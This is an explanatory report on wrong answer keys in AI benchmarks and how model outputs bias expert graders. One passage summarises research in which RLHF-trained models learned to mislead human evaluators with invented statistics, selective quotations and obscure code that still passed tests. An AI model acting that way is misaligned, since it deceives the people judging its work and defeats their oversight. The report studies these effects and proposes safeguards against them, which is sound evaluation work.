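In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It combined its own literature-search agent with assessments by independent experts, according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder reports that 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading.

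A paper that contradicts a key is a good reason to doubt it, but doesn't prove it wrong. HLE accepted questions based on unpublished research, and a contributor who has run an experiment may be right where the published papers are wrong. Some multiple-choice questions also asked only for the most plausible option, so an auditor who looks for a paper confirming the answer in general could reject a key that is still the best choice on the list.

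The Center for AI Safety and colleagues, who developed HLE, reviewed its biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that about 18% were disputed. They used several reviewers per question and let the question's author reply to objections. Counting a question as disputed whenever one reviewer dissented would have raised the rate to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. The developers defend the lower figure by arguing that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer key and that the others had missed.

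This is a reasonable defence. The mathematicians in *IMProofBench* likewise rejected some valid proofs because they did not know a theorem. But the question writers stood to gain prizes and co-authorship, and a confident writer may persuade reviewers to drop correct objections. The true error rate could well lie between 18% and 25%, although neither figure is a firm limit. Neither method would catch a mistaken belief shared by the question writer and all the reviewers.

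The developers report a rate of 15.4% for the benchmark as a whole. Before release, they recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, and used the results to remove or revise questions with similar problems. They then repeated the exercise on 200 new questions and discussed the flagged errors with the authors until they reached consensus. Sampling error alone gives the result a margin of about five percentage points either way. Solving a question is a much better check than reading it, but students who could not solve a question would have had little basis for challenging its answer key.

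### Rechecking the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. They assessed each question, its answer and its written solution separately. Outside experts reviewed each part, several models attempted each question repeatedly, and the team's own experts made the final decision. The team kept 668 questions unchanged. Where they thought a faulty question could be repaired without changing what it tested, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and other experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

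Some of the errors were clear-cut. In one mathematics question, the key was a general formula that gave the wrong result when the auditors worked small cases by hand. A medical question described complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. Its key placed the damage in the reticular formation instead of the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

About half of the answers to the 1,832 questions that did not pass the first stage were valid, so the 668 that passed do not imply that 73% of the keys were wrong. Many revisions repaired only the written solution, which does not affect a model's score. Many of the uncertain questions came from engineering and the humanities, where the auditors often lacked the means to verify the answer.

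We estimate from the published scores that about 26% of the text-only questions had changes to their wording or key, which could affect a model's result. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by 29.94 percentage points on the changed questions and by 7.78 on the full text-only set. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up 7.78 / 29.94 of the set, or about 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models in the comparison, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The share of wrong keys could be lower than 26%, because some changes corrected only the wording or notation, or higher, because some wrong keys probably remain among the uncertain questions.

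| Figure | What it counts | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | Expert disagreement after discussion with the author | A sample of 200 from all subjects |
| 18% | Expert disagreement, with several reviewers and replies from the author | Biology, chemistry and health |
| 25% | At least one reviewer objected | Biology, chemistry and health |
| 26% | Wording or key revised (calculated from model scores) | Text-only questions from all subjects |
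| 29% | Answers incorrect or misleading, judged against published papers | 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology |
| 46% | Any part revised, including the written solution | All 2,500 |

These figures could all be correct. For estimating how far wrong answer keys lower a model's score, the 46% deserves little weight, and the 29% should not be applied to mathematics, which makes up 41% of the exam.

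### FrontierMath

Expert review can miss errors even in mathematics, where a proof can settle whether an answer is correct. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems written by mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Other expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors that needed correcting in about 1 in 20 problems.

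In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June after a human review. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together these are 42% of the original 350, more than eight times as high as the earlier count. The rate was 43% in the three lower difficulty tiers and 38% in the top tier, so the most difficult problems were not the main source of errors.

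The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors. If 42% of the problems had errors and the reviewers caught every one, they would find one error or none in a random sample of 20 problems about three times in 10,000, so bad luck in the first sample is an unlikely explanation. If the problems they saw were typical of the later set, and both reviews applied the same standard, they caught about one in eight errors.

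A mathematician who reads the author's solution can find every step plausible and overlook a missing factor of two. To notice it, they might have to solve the problem independently, which would take hours or days. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". FrontierMath accepts only an exact final answer, so a slip that a colleague would forgive in a paper makes the answer key wrong.

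The low estimate also affected conclusions about what models could do. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve at most about 70% of the problems. It set aside a further 10% as a cautious allowance for errors and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably too hard. An allowance of 42% would have left no remainder, because the two shares would add up to more than 100%. Either the 70% was too high or models had matched the keys of some faulty problems. After the corrections, scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed much the same.

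### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in open-source software. Its answer key is a set of automated tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the bug. A model's solution counts as correct if it passes all of them. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of these problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. Three experts reviewed each problem independently, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

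OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One such problem had tests for three bugs, but its description covered only one.

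The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which OpenAI selected because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 runs. If none of the other 362 problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, the rate for the full set would be 82 / 500, or 16.4%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Overly strict tests should be rare among problems that o3 solved reliably, but tests that accept bad solutions would not have made o3 fail, so the audit would have missed them.

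### Why selecting for difficulty concentrates errors

HLE kept only questions that models answered incorrectly according to its answer key, and OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed. Both procedures are more likely to select faulty items, because a model's answer can be marked wrong either when the question is hard or when the key is wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them (5%) with wrong keys. Models match the key on 80% of the other 950 and never match a wrong key. If the organisers keep only the questions on which models miss the key, they will keep 190 questions with right keys and all 50 with wrong ones. The share of wrong keys rises to 50 / 240, or about 21%, because the filter removes most of the questions with right keys.

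If w is the share of wrong keys among submissions and m is the share of right keys that models match, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − m))

For w = 5%, this gives:

| Right keys that models match | Wrong keys among the questions kept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

As models improve, a larger share of the surviving questions have wrong answer keys. If a model matched 95% of the correct keys, more than half of the surviving questions would have wrong keys.

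Models can match a wrong key when the error is a common one, such as an outdated claim that appears in many textbooks, so the assumption that they never do is too strong. If models matched a quarter of the wrong keys, the 21% would fall to about 16%. If careful human reviewers checked the questions after the filter, and caught half of the wrong keys without rejecting any right ones, the share would fall from 21% to about 12%. HLE's reviewers, however, were not asked to verify the solutions.

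We don't know what share of the answers submitted to HLE were wrong, but the filter removed so many questions that even a small share could matter. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts (19%) passed. If 5% of attempts had wrong answer keys and all of these passed, they would make up about 27% of the questions that reached reviewers. This is a rough estimate, because contributors could revise a question and try again. Retrying may have made the problem worse, since a contributor with a right answer might need several versions before every model failed, while one with a wrong answer would usually succeed on the first attempt. Because prize money was available, contributors had little reason to question why the models had failed.

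The numbers for SWE-bench Verified fit the same formula. If the 82 faulty problems were the only ones among the 500 (w = 16.4%), then o3 consistently solved 362 of the 418 sound problems (m = 86.6%). With these values, the formula reproduces the 59.4% that OpenAI found.

Grader developers can run into this problem without filtering for difficulty. If they build a trusted set from cases where earlier graders disagreed with the experts, because those cases seem most informative, they will collect a disproportionate number of label errors. Hard cases are still worth including, but their labels need more checking, and failures on them are weaker evidence against a grader.

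### Finding errors through model dissent

Auditors can use the same selection effect to find wrong keys faster, by checking the questions that models miss. In the example above, about one in five of those questions has a wrong key, compared with one in 20 overall.

A stricter signal, such as several models independently agreeing on an answer that differs from the key, can do better. If this happens for 60% of wrong keys but only 2% of right ones, it will flag 30 of the 50 wrong keys and 19 of the 950 right ones. Reviewers would read only 49 questions out of 1,000, and 61% of those would have a wrong key. The result depends heavily on the 2% assumption. Models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, and if they agreed on a wrong answer to 10% of the questions with right keys, only about a quarter of the flagged keys would be wrong.

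Models' stated confidence can also help identify faulty questions and keys. On the questions whose wording or key Zhai and colleagues revised, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 after the revision, so much of its apparent overconfidence had come from faulty questions and keys. However, models tended to be less confident on questions with faulty wording, and their confidence rose by 2 to 11 points once the wording was repaired. When a model confidently disagrees with the key, the key may therefore be wrong. Low confidence may indicate an ambiguous question, but it is a poor signal on its own because models may also be unsure about questions that are merely hard.

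*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* provides the best evidence that this kind of screening works. In it, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks that it had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 (87%) as broken. A separate review, in which AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, identified 200. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

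The filter evidently raised few false alarms, at least by the engineers' standard. The engineers had to judge each task before reading the automated analysis, which should have limited its influence, but they saw only tasks already flagged as suspect. The other 445 tasks did not get the same review, so the audit does not show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

### Whether corrections favour the models

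One objection to this method is that it moves the labels towards the models' answers. A benchmark is supposed to measure models against human experts, but if the experts reconsider their answers whenever a model disagrees, the models have some influence over the standard used to judge them.

The risk is real even if reviewers are careful. In the earlier example, the models' answers differed from 190 right keys and 50 wrong ones. Suppose reviewers correct all 50 wrong keys but are wrongly persuaded by the models' answers to change 5% of the right ones. The number of wrong keys would fall from 50 to about 10, a large improvement. But the remaining errors would all match the models' answers, so the models' scores would be slightly too high, whereas before the review they were too low. Reviewers would also never see wrong keys that the models happen to match, as in any check limited to disputed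 items.

Zhai and colleagues were aware of this danger, so they treated models' disagreement with a key only as a reason to recheck it, and did not accept agreement between models as proof that a key was right. But models also proposed some of the repairs, so they could influence the new keys more directly. We can't tell from the large increase in scores afterwards whether this mattered, because scores would rise whether the experts had corrected real errors or deferred to the models. There is no sign that Alibaba's revisions favoured its own model, Qwen3-Max, whose gain of 34 points on the revised questions was the median of the seven models compared.

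The objection is more serious for some types of item than others. If a model's disagreement leads a mathematician to check a formula on small cases, the calculation settles the question, regardless of who raised the doubt. The objection has more force when both answers are defensible. One HLE question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asked what acceptance rate to expect if the same model were used for both steps. The original key was "less than 1", because small numerical differences between computations on a graphics chip can cause occasional rejections. The auditors changed it to "exactly 1", which is correct in theory. An engineer running the check on real hardware might still prefer the original answer, and it would have been better to clarify the question than to change the key.

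A model's agreement with an answer key can also be misleading. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software, which it had evidently seen during training. An auditor who checked only the tasks where the model disagreed with the key would have missed these faulty tests.

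## How model outputs sway the experts who judge them

Experts who label a trusted set judge text that a model wrote, whereas the reviewers who let wrong answer keys through were mostly checking work by other people. A machine can influence the experts' verdicts in two ways. In persuasion, the output is wrong but so convincing that the expert passes it. In anchoring, the expert sees a machine's suggested verdict, such as a draft score from the grader, and stays too close to it. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion automation bias. Hiding the grader's score from the experts prevents anchoring on it but not persuasion, so it matters which of the two a study tested.

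### Models trained for human approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters tend to accept a certain kind of wrong answer as correct, this training will reward that kind of answer.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this kind of persuasion in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models of the time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice; in the other, a model wrote programs. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. They approved more of the outputs after RLHF, although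 these were hardly more correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they passed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

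The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed cannot explain the increase. The reading questions had two options, so the evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

After the training, the reading model supported wrong answers with convincing invented statistics, selective quotations from the passage, and arguments that contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but could still pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on true correctness, it misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

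The programming results also show how tuning a grader to human labels can favor a less accurate grader. The reward for this task crudely imitated a human evaluator by approving any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation among the evaluators themselves (0.63). The correct verdicts, based on the full set of tests, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the evaluators'. If these evaluators had supplied the gold labels, a grader that ran only the two easiest tests would have scored higher than one that was always correct.

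### How far these evaluators stand in for experts

The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words). Hardly anyone can read that much in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely largely on the model's argument. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an expert who checks each claim would be wrong. The ten programming evaluators were engineering and computer science students with Python experience. They are a better stand-in for experts because they had ten minutes and could run the code, though most professional engineers would have more experience.

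Time may matter as much as qualifications. An expert working outside their specialty, and as rushed as the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam were, is in much the same position as the evaluators in the reading task.

People with relevant experience can miss errors in what they review, even when no machine suggests a verdict. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate teaching videos. The narration of one video, about meiosis (the cell division that produces eggs and sperm), placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Teaching experience was not enough to spot this mistake, which took knowledge of biology. We can't tell from one example whether the quality of the presentation made the error harder to notice.

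*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) also studied persuasion. Evaluators judged answers from several anonymised chatbots to interdisciplinary tasks, so few were probably specialists in everything they read. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong but well-formed answers. They also tended to blur criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. This could affect a trusted set in which experts score each criterion separately, because an answer that reads well might score higher on all of them.

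### Error rates that change with the outputs

Suppose experts miss 60% of persuasive wrong answers and 10% of plain ones. At first, 20% of a model's wrong answers are persuasive, so the experts miss

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 20%

of all wrong answers. The developers then train the model for approval, and the persuasive share rises to 80%. The experts now miss

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 50%.

They are exactly as good as before at judging each kind of answer, but their specificity has dropped from 80% to 50%.

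If 300 of every 1,000 answers are wrong both before and after the training, and the experts pass all the right ones, they will pass 760 answers from the old model, including 60 wrong ones, and 850 from the new model, including 150 wrong ones. The new model will appear nine percentage points better although it makes just as many mistakes. A team that corrects for missed errors by assuming the experts still miss 20% of them will estimate that about 188 of the new model's answers are wrong, instead of 300.

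The same shift can happen without training for approval, because a model improves. Of the original 300 wrong answers, 60 were persuasive and 240 were plain. If the developers eliminate 225 of the plain ones, 75 wrong answers remain, and 80% of them are persuasive. The model now makes far fewer mistakes, but the experts miss half of them. Developers therefore need to measure their experts' error rate again when the model outputs change substantially.

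### Anchoring on a suggested verdict

Most of the evidence on anchoring comes from medicine, where the subjects are domain experts or trainees who diagnose patients rather than grade chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

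*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers, grouped by experience, examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion, wrong suggestion | Falsely marked scans rated unremarkable: without AI, with AI |
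|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7%, 19.8% | 63.3%, 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3%, 24.8% | 60.0%, 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3%, 45.5% | 63.3%, 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but the very experienced mammogram readers still did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. It is unclear how much of that drop the wrong suggestions caused. As *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out, their accuracy was compared with their accuracy under correct suggestions, not with unaided reading. On their own, the radiologists might have scored below the 82.3% they reached with correct suggestions, in which case part of the gap is a benefit of correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. The brain scan study does have an unaided comparison, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so wrong suggestions may affect very experienced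 readers more than the results show.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. That rate would be less surprising in a grader still under development.

A model's failure to flag a problem can also mislead experts. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But developers who highlight only the passages that an automated grader flags as doubtful should expect experts to look less carefully at the rest.

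Written advice from a chatbot has a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Blinded reviewers scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the effect on those cases was about twice as large.

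About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. As with the mammograms, the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course offered some protection. Fluent advice can also persuade, so anchoring may not be the only cause of the result.

Experts can resist a wrong suggestion on one question and follow it on the next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw AI estimates of breast cancer risk that were sometimes wrong. When the estimate was wrong but the residents still chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the estimate 19.4% of the time. Similarly, an expert labeling a trusted set might correctly describe an answer's flaw but still pass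 the answer, as the grader suggested.

AI advice can also change an expert's confidence without changing the verdict. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who revised only their confidence after seeing AI output did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Developers who use experts' stated confidence to decide which labels to recheck should therefore collect it before showing the experts any machine verdict.

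Dong and colleagues tested anchoring in a setting much closer to calibrating a grader, because experienced teachers scored outputs and the machine was itself a grader. The 12 teachers first rated the videos blind. They then saw the machine's scores from 1 to 5 with its reasons, indicated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the machine's scores with ones at least two points off, which left 26 usable planted errors. They warned the teachers that the machine could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

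The teachers clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off, and only 55% of those four points off, which is the difference between the lowest and highest scores on this scale.

Teachers often left their own rating unchanged even when they noticed a planted error. The error was in the machine's score, so a teacher whose blind rating was right did well to keep it. Teachers revised 21% of their 312 ratings on the items with planted errors, and 17% of those revisions, about 11 ratings, moved towards the planted score and away from the reference. So although teachers let most planted errors pass without clear objection, they rarely adopted them, perhaps because they had already committed to a score. They were also slow to accept good advice, revising only 17% of their ratings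 where the machine was right.

### When advice makes experts more accurate

Correct advice can help experts considerably. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with or without suggestions from GPT-4. Seeing a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised their accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no advice. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

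Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors, but their figures support this only in part. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time with the plain diagnosis. With the list, they repeated the top suggestion in 63% to 80% of such cases. Reasoning therefore seems to protect experts from the model's errors better than a list does, but not better than a plain diagnosis.

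Sánchez also reviews large randomised trials in which AI improved detection. In Swedish breast screening, it raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, it raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez suggests that AI may help most when an expert can check its output easily, for example by looking at a marked spot, whereas checking a diagnosis in prose takes almost as much thought as making one. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the results of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it evidently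 failed to use much of its good advice.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measured benefit and harm in the same X-ray readers, some of whom were students. The readers recorded a diagnosis and then saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at every error rate, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 74% of cases (13.4 / 18.2). For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold is about 58%.

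For a patient, the accuracy of the diagnosis is what matters. Developers also need gold labels to expose the grader's mistakes, and labels can become more accurate overall while exposing fewer of them. Suppose a grader gives yes/no verdicts on 1,000 outputs and is right on 800. Experts who work blind are right 85% of the time, both where the grader is right and where it is wrong. Experts who see the grader's verdict first are right on 95% of the items where it is right but on only 60% of those where it is wrong. Seeing the verdict raises the experts' overall accuracy from 85% to 88%, but the share of the grader's mistakes that their labels expose falls from 85% to 60%.

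| | Blind labels | Labels given after seeing the grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 85% | 88% |
| Grader's apparent accuracy (true value 80%) | 71% | 84% |
| Grader's 200 mistakes that the labels expose | 170 | 120 |

The blind labels understate the grader's accuracy, but a team that knows how often blind experts err can correct for this. The assisted labels overstate it and hide 80 of the grader's mistakes, compared with 30 for the blind labels. The problem is worst when the advice comes from the grader under test. Advice from a different model would cause a similar problem to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes.

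In the teaching videos, on items without planted errors, the teachers' average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the grader's scores, and their alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues treat the higher agreement as independent evidence that the grader helped teachers reach more consistent judgements. It did make them more consistent, but raters who see the same scores will agree more even if those scores are wrong.

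The 0.14-point gain in accuracy is also less certain than it looks. A single researcher set the reference after reading the grader's comments, and the gain falls to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the reference is based only on the blind ratings. No comparison group rated the videos a second time without AI, so part of the gain might come from rating them twice.

Banning machine advice altogether would also have a drawback, because experts can miss errors that a grader catches. The grader flagged the error about DNA in the meiosis video after each of the 12 teachers had accepted the explanation.

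### Safeguards

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have experts record a verdict before they see the machine's, as OpenAI required of the engineers who audited SWE-Bench Pro. The blind verdict should be kept as a separate label, because experts who have recorded one can still change their minds for the worse, as the X-ray readers did. When an expert switches, the item can go to adjudication, with the earlier labels shown or hidden. None of these studies compared experts who recorded a verdict first with experts who did not, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

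Experts who give a blind verdict can still be persuaded by the output, because they have to read it to judge it. For questions with a right answer, experts could write down their own answer, or at least the points a good answer must contain, before they read the model's. This takes longer, but a plausible argument from the model is then less likely to be the only one they have considered.

Hiding the source of an output can stop experts from favouring or punishing a particular model, but it didn't prevent persuasion in the study by Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators never knew which version they were judging. Developers need to hide suggestions from experts entirely, not just the source. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

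A warning may help experts who must see a model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one on 72 AI-trained physicians. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. The warning gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic light, based on the average assessment of three models from other families. Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

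The trial can't show which half of the cue worked. It may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers inserted the errors, and other models may spot those more easily than mistakes that models commonly make. A green light on a mistake that all the models share would make the experts' judgments worse.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. In a study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who received systematically biased AI predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. DHInsights (2026) describes a skin lesion study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations sometimes did more harm than good. Dratsch proposed other measures to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), including showing the probability of each output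 and making users feel accountable for their decisions.

Developers can measure how many errors experts miss by planting known errors among the items, though this does not by itself make the experts more accurate. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. With the rates in the earlier example, experts would catch 90% of planted errors if these were all plain, but miss half of the new model's actual mistakes. Wrong answers from the current model that were exposed by a calculation or a thorough set of tests are better than invented errors. Developers also need to plant enough errors to get a precise estimate. If an expert catches about half of 30 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points either way.

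Requiring the model to supply evidence can backfire. Invented statistics helped persuade evaluators in the reading task, and Oliveira and colleagues found that superficially plausible citations concealed deeper errors. It makes more sense to require the expert to support each verdict, for instance with a passage from a current guideline that they found without following the model's references. None of these trials tested such a rule, and it would also need to set a standard for the evidence. The programming evaluators ran their own tests, but they averaged only 2.4 per program in a pilot study and avoided complex inputs, such as very large numbers. For code, a useful rule would therefore specify which kinds of input an expert must try before passing a program.

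## Combining independent expert labels by vote or statistical model

Experts who label without seeing a machine's verdict or one another's usually make careless mistakes on different items, so taking a vote among several labels per item can correct many of them. Voting does not correct mistakes that the experts share, and neither does a statistical model that weights the experts by their estimated accuracy.

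### Majority vote

Suppose three experts label a yes/no item that has a right answer, and each is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.85³ = 0.614. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.325, since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939, so voting cuts the share of wrong labels from 15% to about 6%.

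If three independent experts each have accuracy a, their majority vote is right with probability 3a² − 2a³. This exceeds a single expert's accuracy by a(1 − a)(2a − 1), which is positive only if a is above 50%.

Now suppose that all three experts mislabel the same 10% of items, perhaps because they learned the same outdated guideline, and err independently on the rest. To keep an overall accuracy of 85%, each must be right on 0.85 / 0.9 = 94.4% of the other items. The majority gets 99.1% of those right and none of the 10%, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.991, or about 89%. Adding more experts who share the same errors barely helps, because the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

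| Experts voting, each 85% accurate | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, all fail together on 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 90.0% |

A vote can make labels worse when experts tend to miss the same kind of problem. Cecil and Freedman's first annotators each caught only 21% of the passages with errors, and a majority vote of three such annotators working independently would catch about 11%. A single flag would still be strong evidence of an error. If 40% of passages contained errors and each annotator falsely flagged 2% of the sound ones, a passage flagged by exactly one of the three would contain an error about 82% of the time, although the majority had passed it.

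### Two experts per item

Many trusted sets have only two labels per item, and two experts cannot form a majority when they disagree. If each expert is independently right 85% of the time, they agree on 74.5% of items, and 97% of the agreed labels are right. If the developer settles the other 25.5% by tossing a coin, 85% of all the final labels are right, the same as with one expert.

Asking a third expert to label only the split items, those on which the first two disagree, without seeing the earlier labels, raises accuracy to 93.9%. Having three experts vote on every item gives the same accuracy, because a third vote cannot change the result where two experts already agree. Labeling only the split items a third time takes about 2.26 labels per item instead of 3. Dropping the split items leaves a set that is 97% accurate but probably lacks many of the difficult cases.

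Counting votes equally also wastes information if some experts are much better than others. When one expert is right 95% of the time and two are right 70% of the time, the majority is right on only 88.9% of items, so the best expert's labels alone would be more accurate. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that if we knew every expert's error rates, the best choice would be the most probable label given which expert chose which label. However, nobody knows these rates in advance.

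### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate experts' error rates without knowing the right answers. One of their examples concerned five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery. The model uses only a record of which label each expert gave each item. It assumes that each item has a true label, that each expert has fixed error rates, and that experts' errors are independent given the true label.

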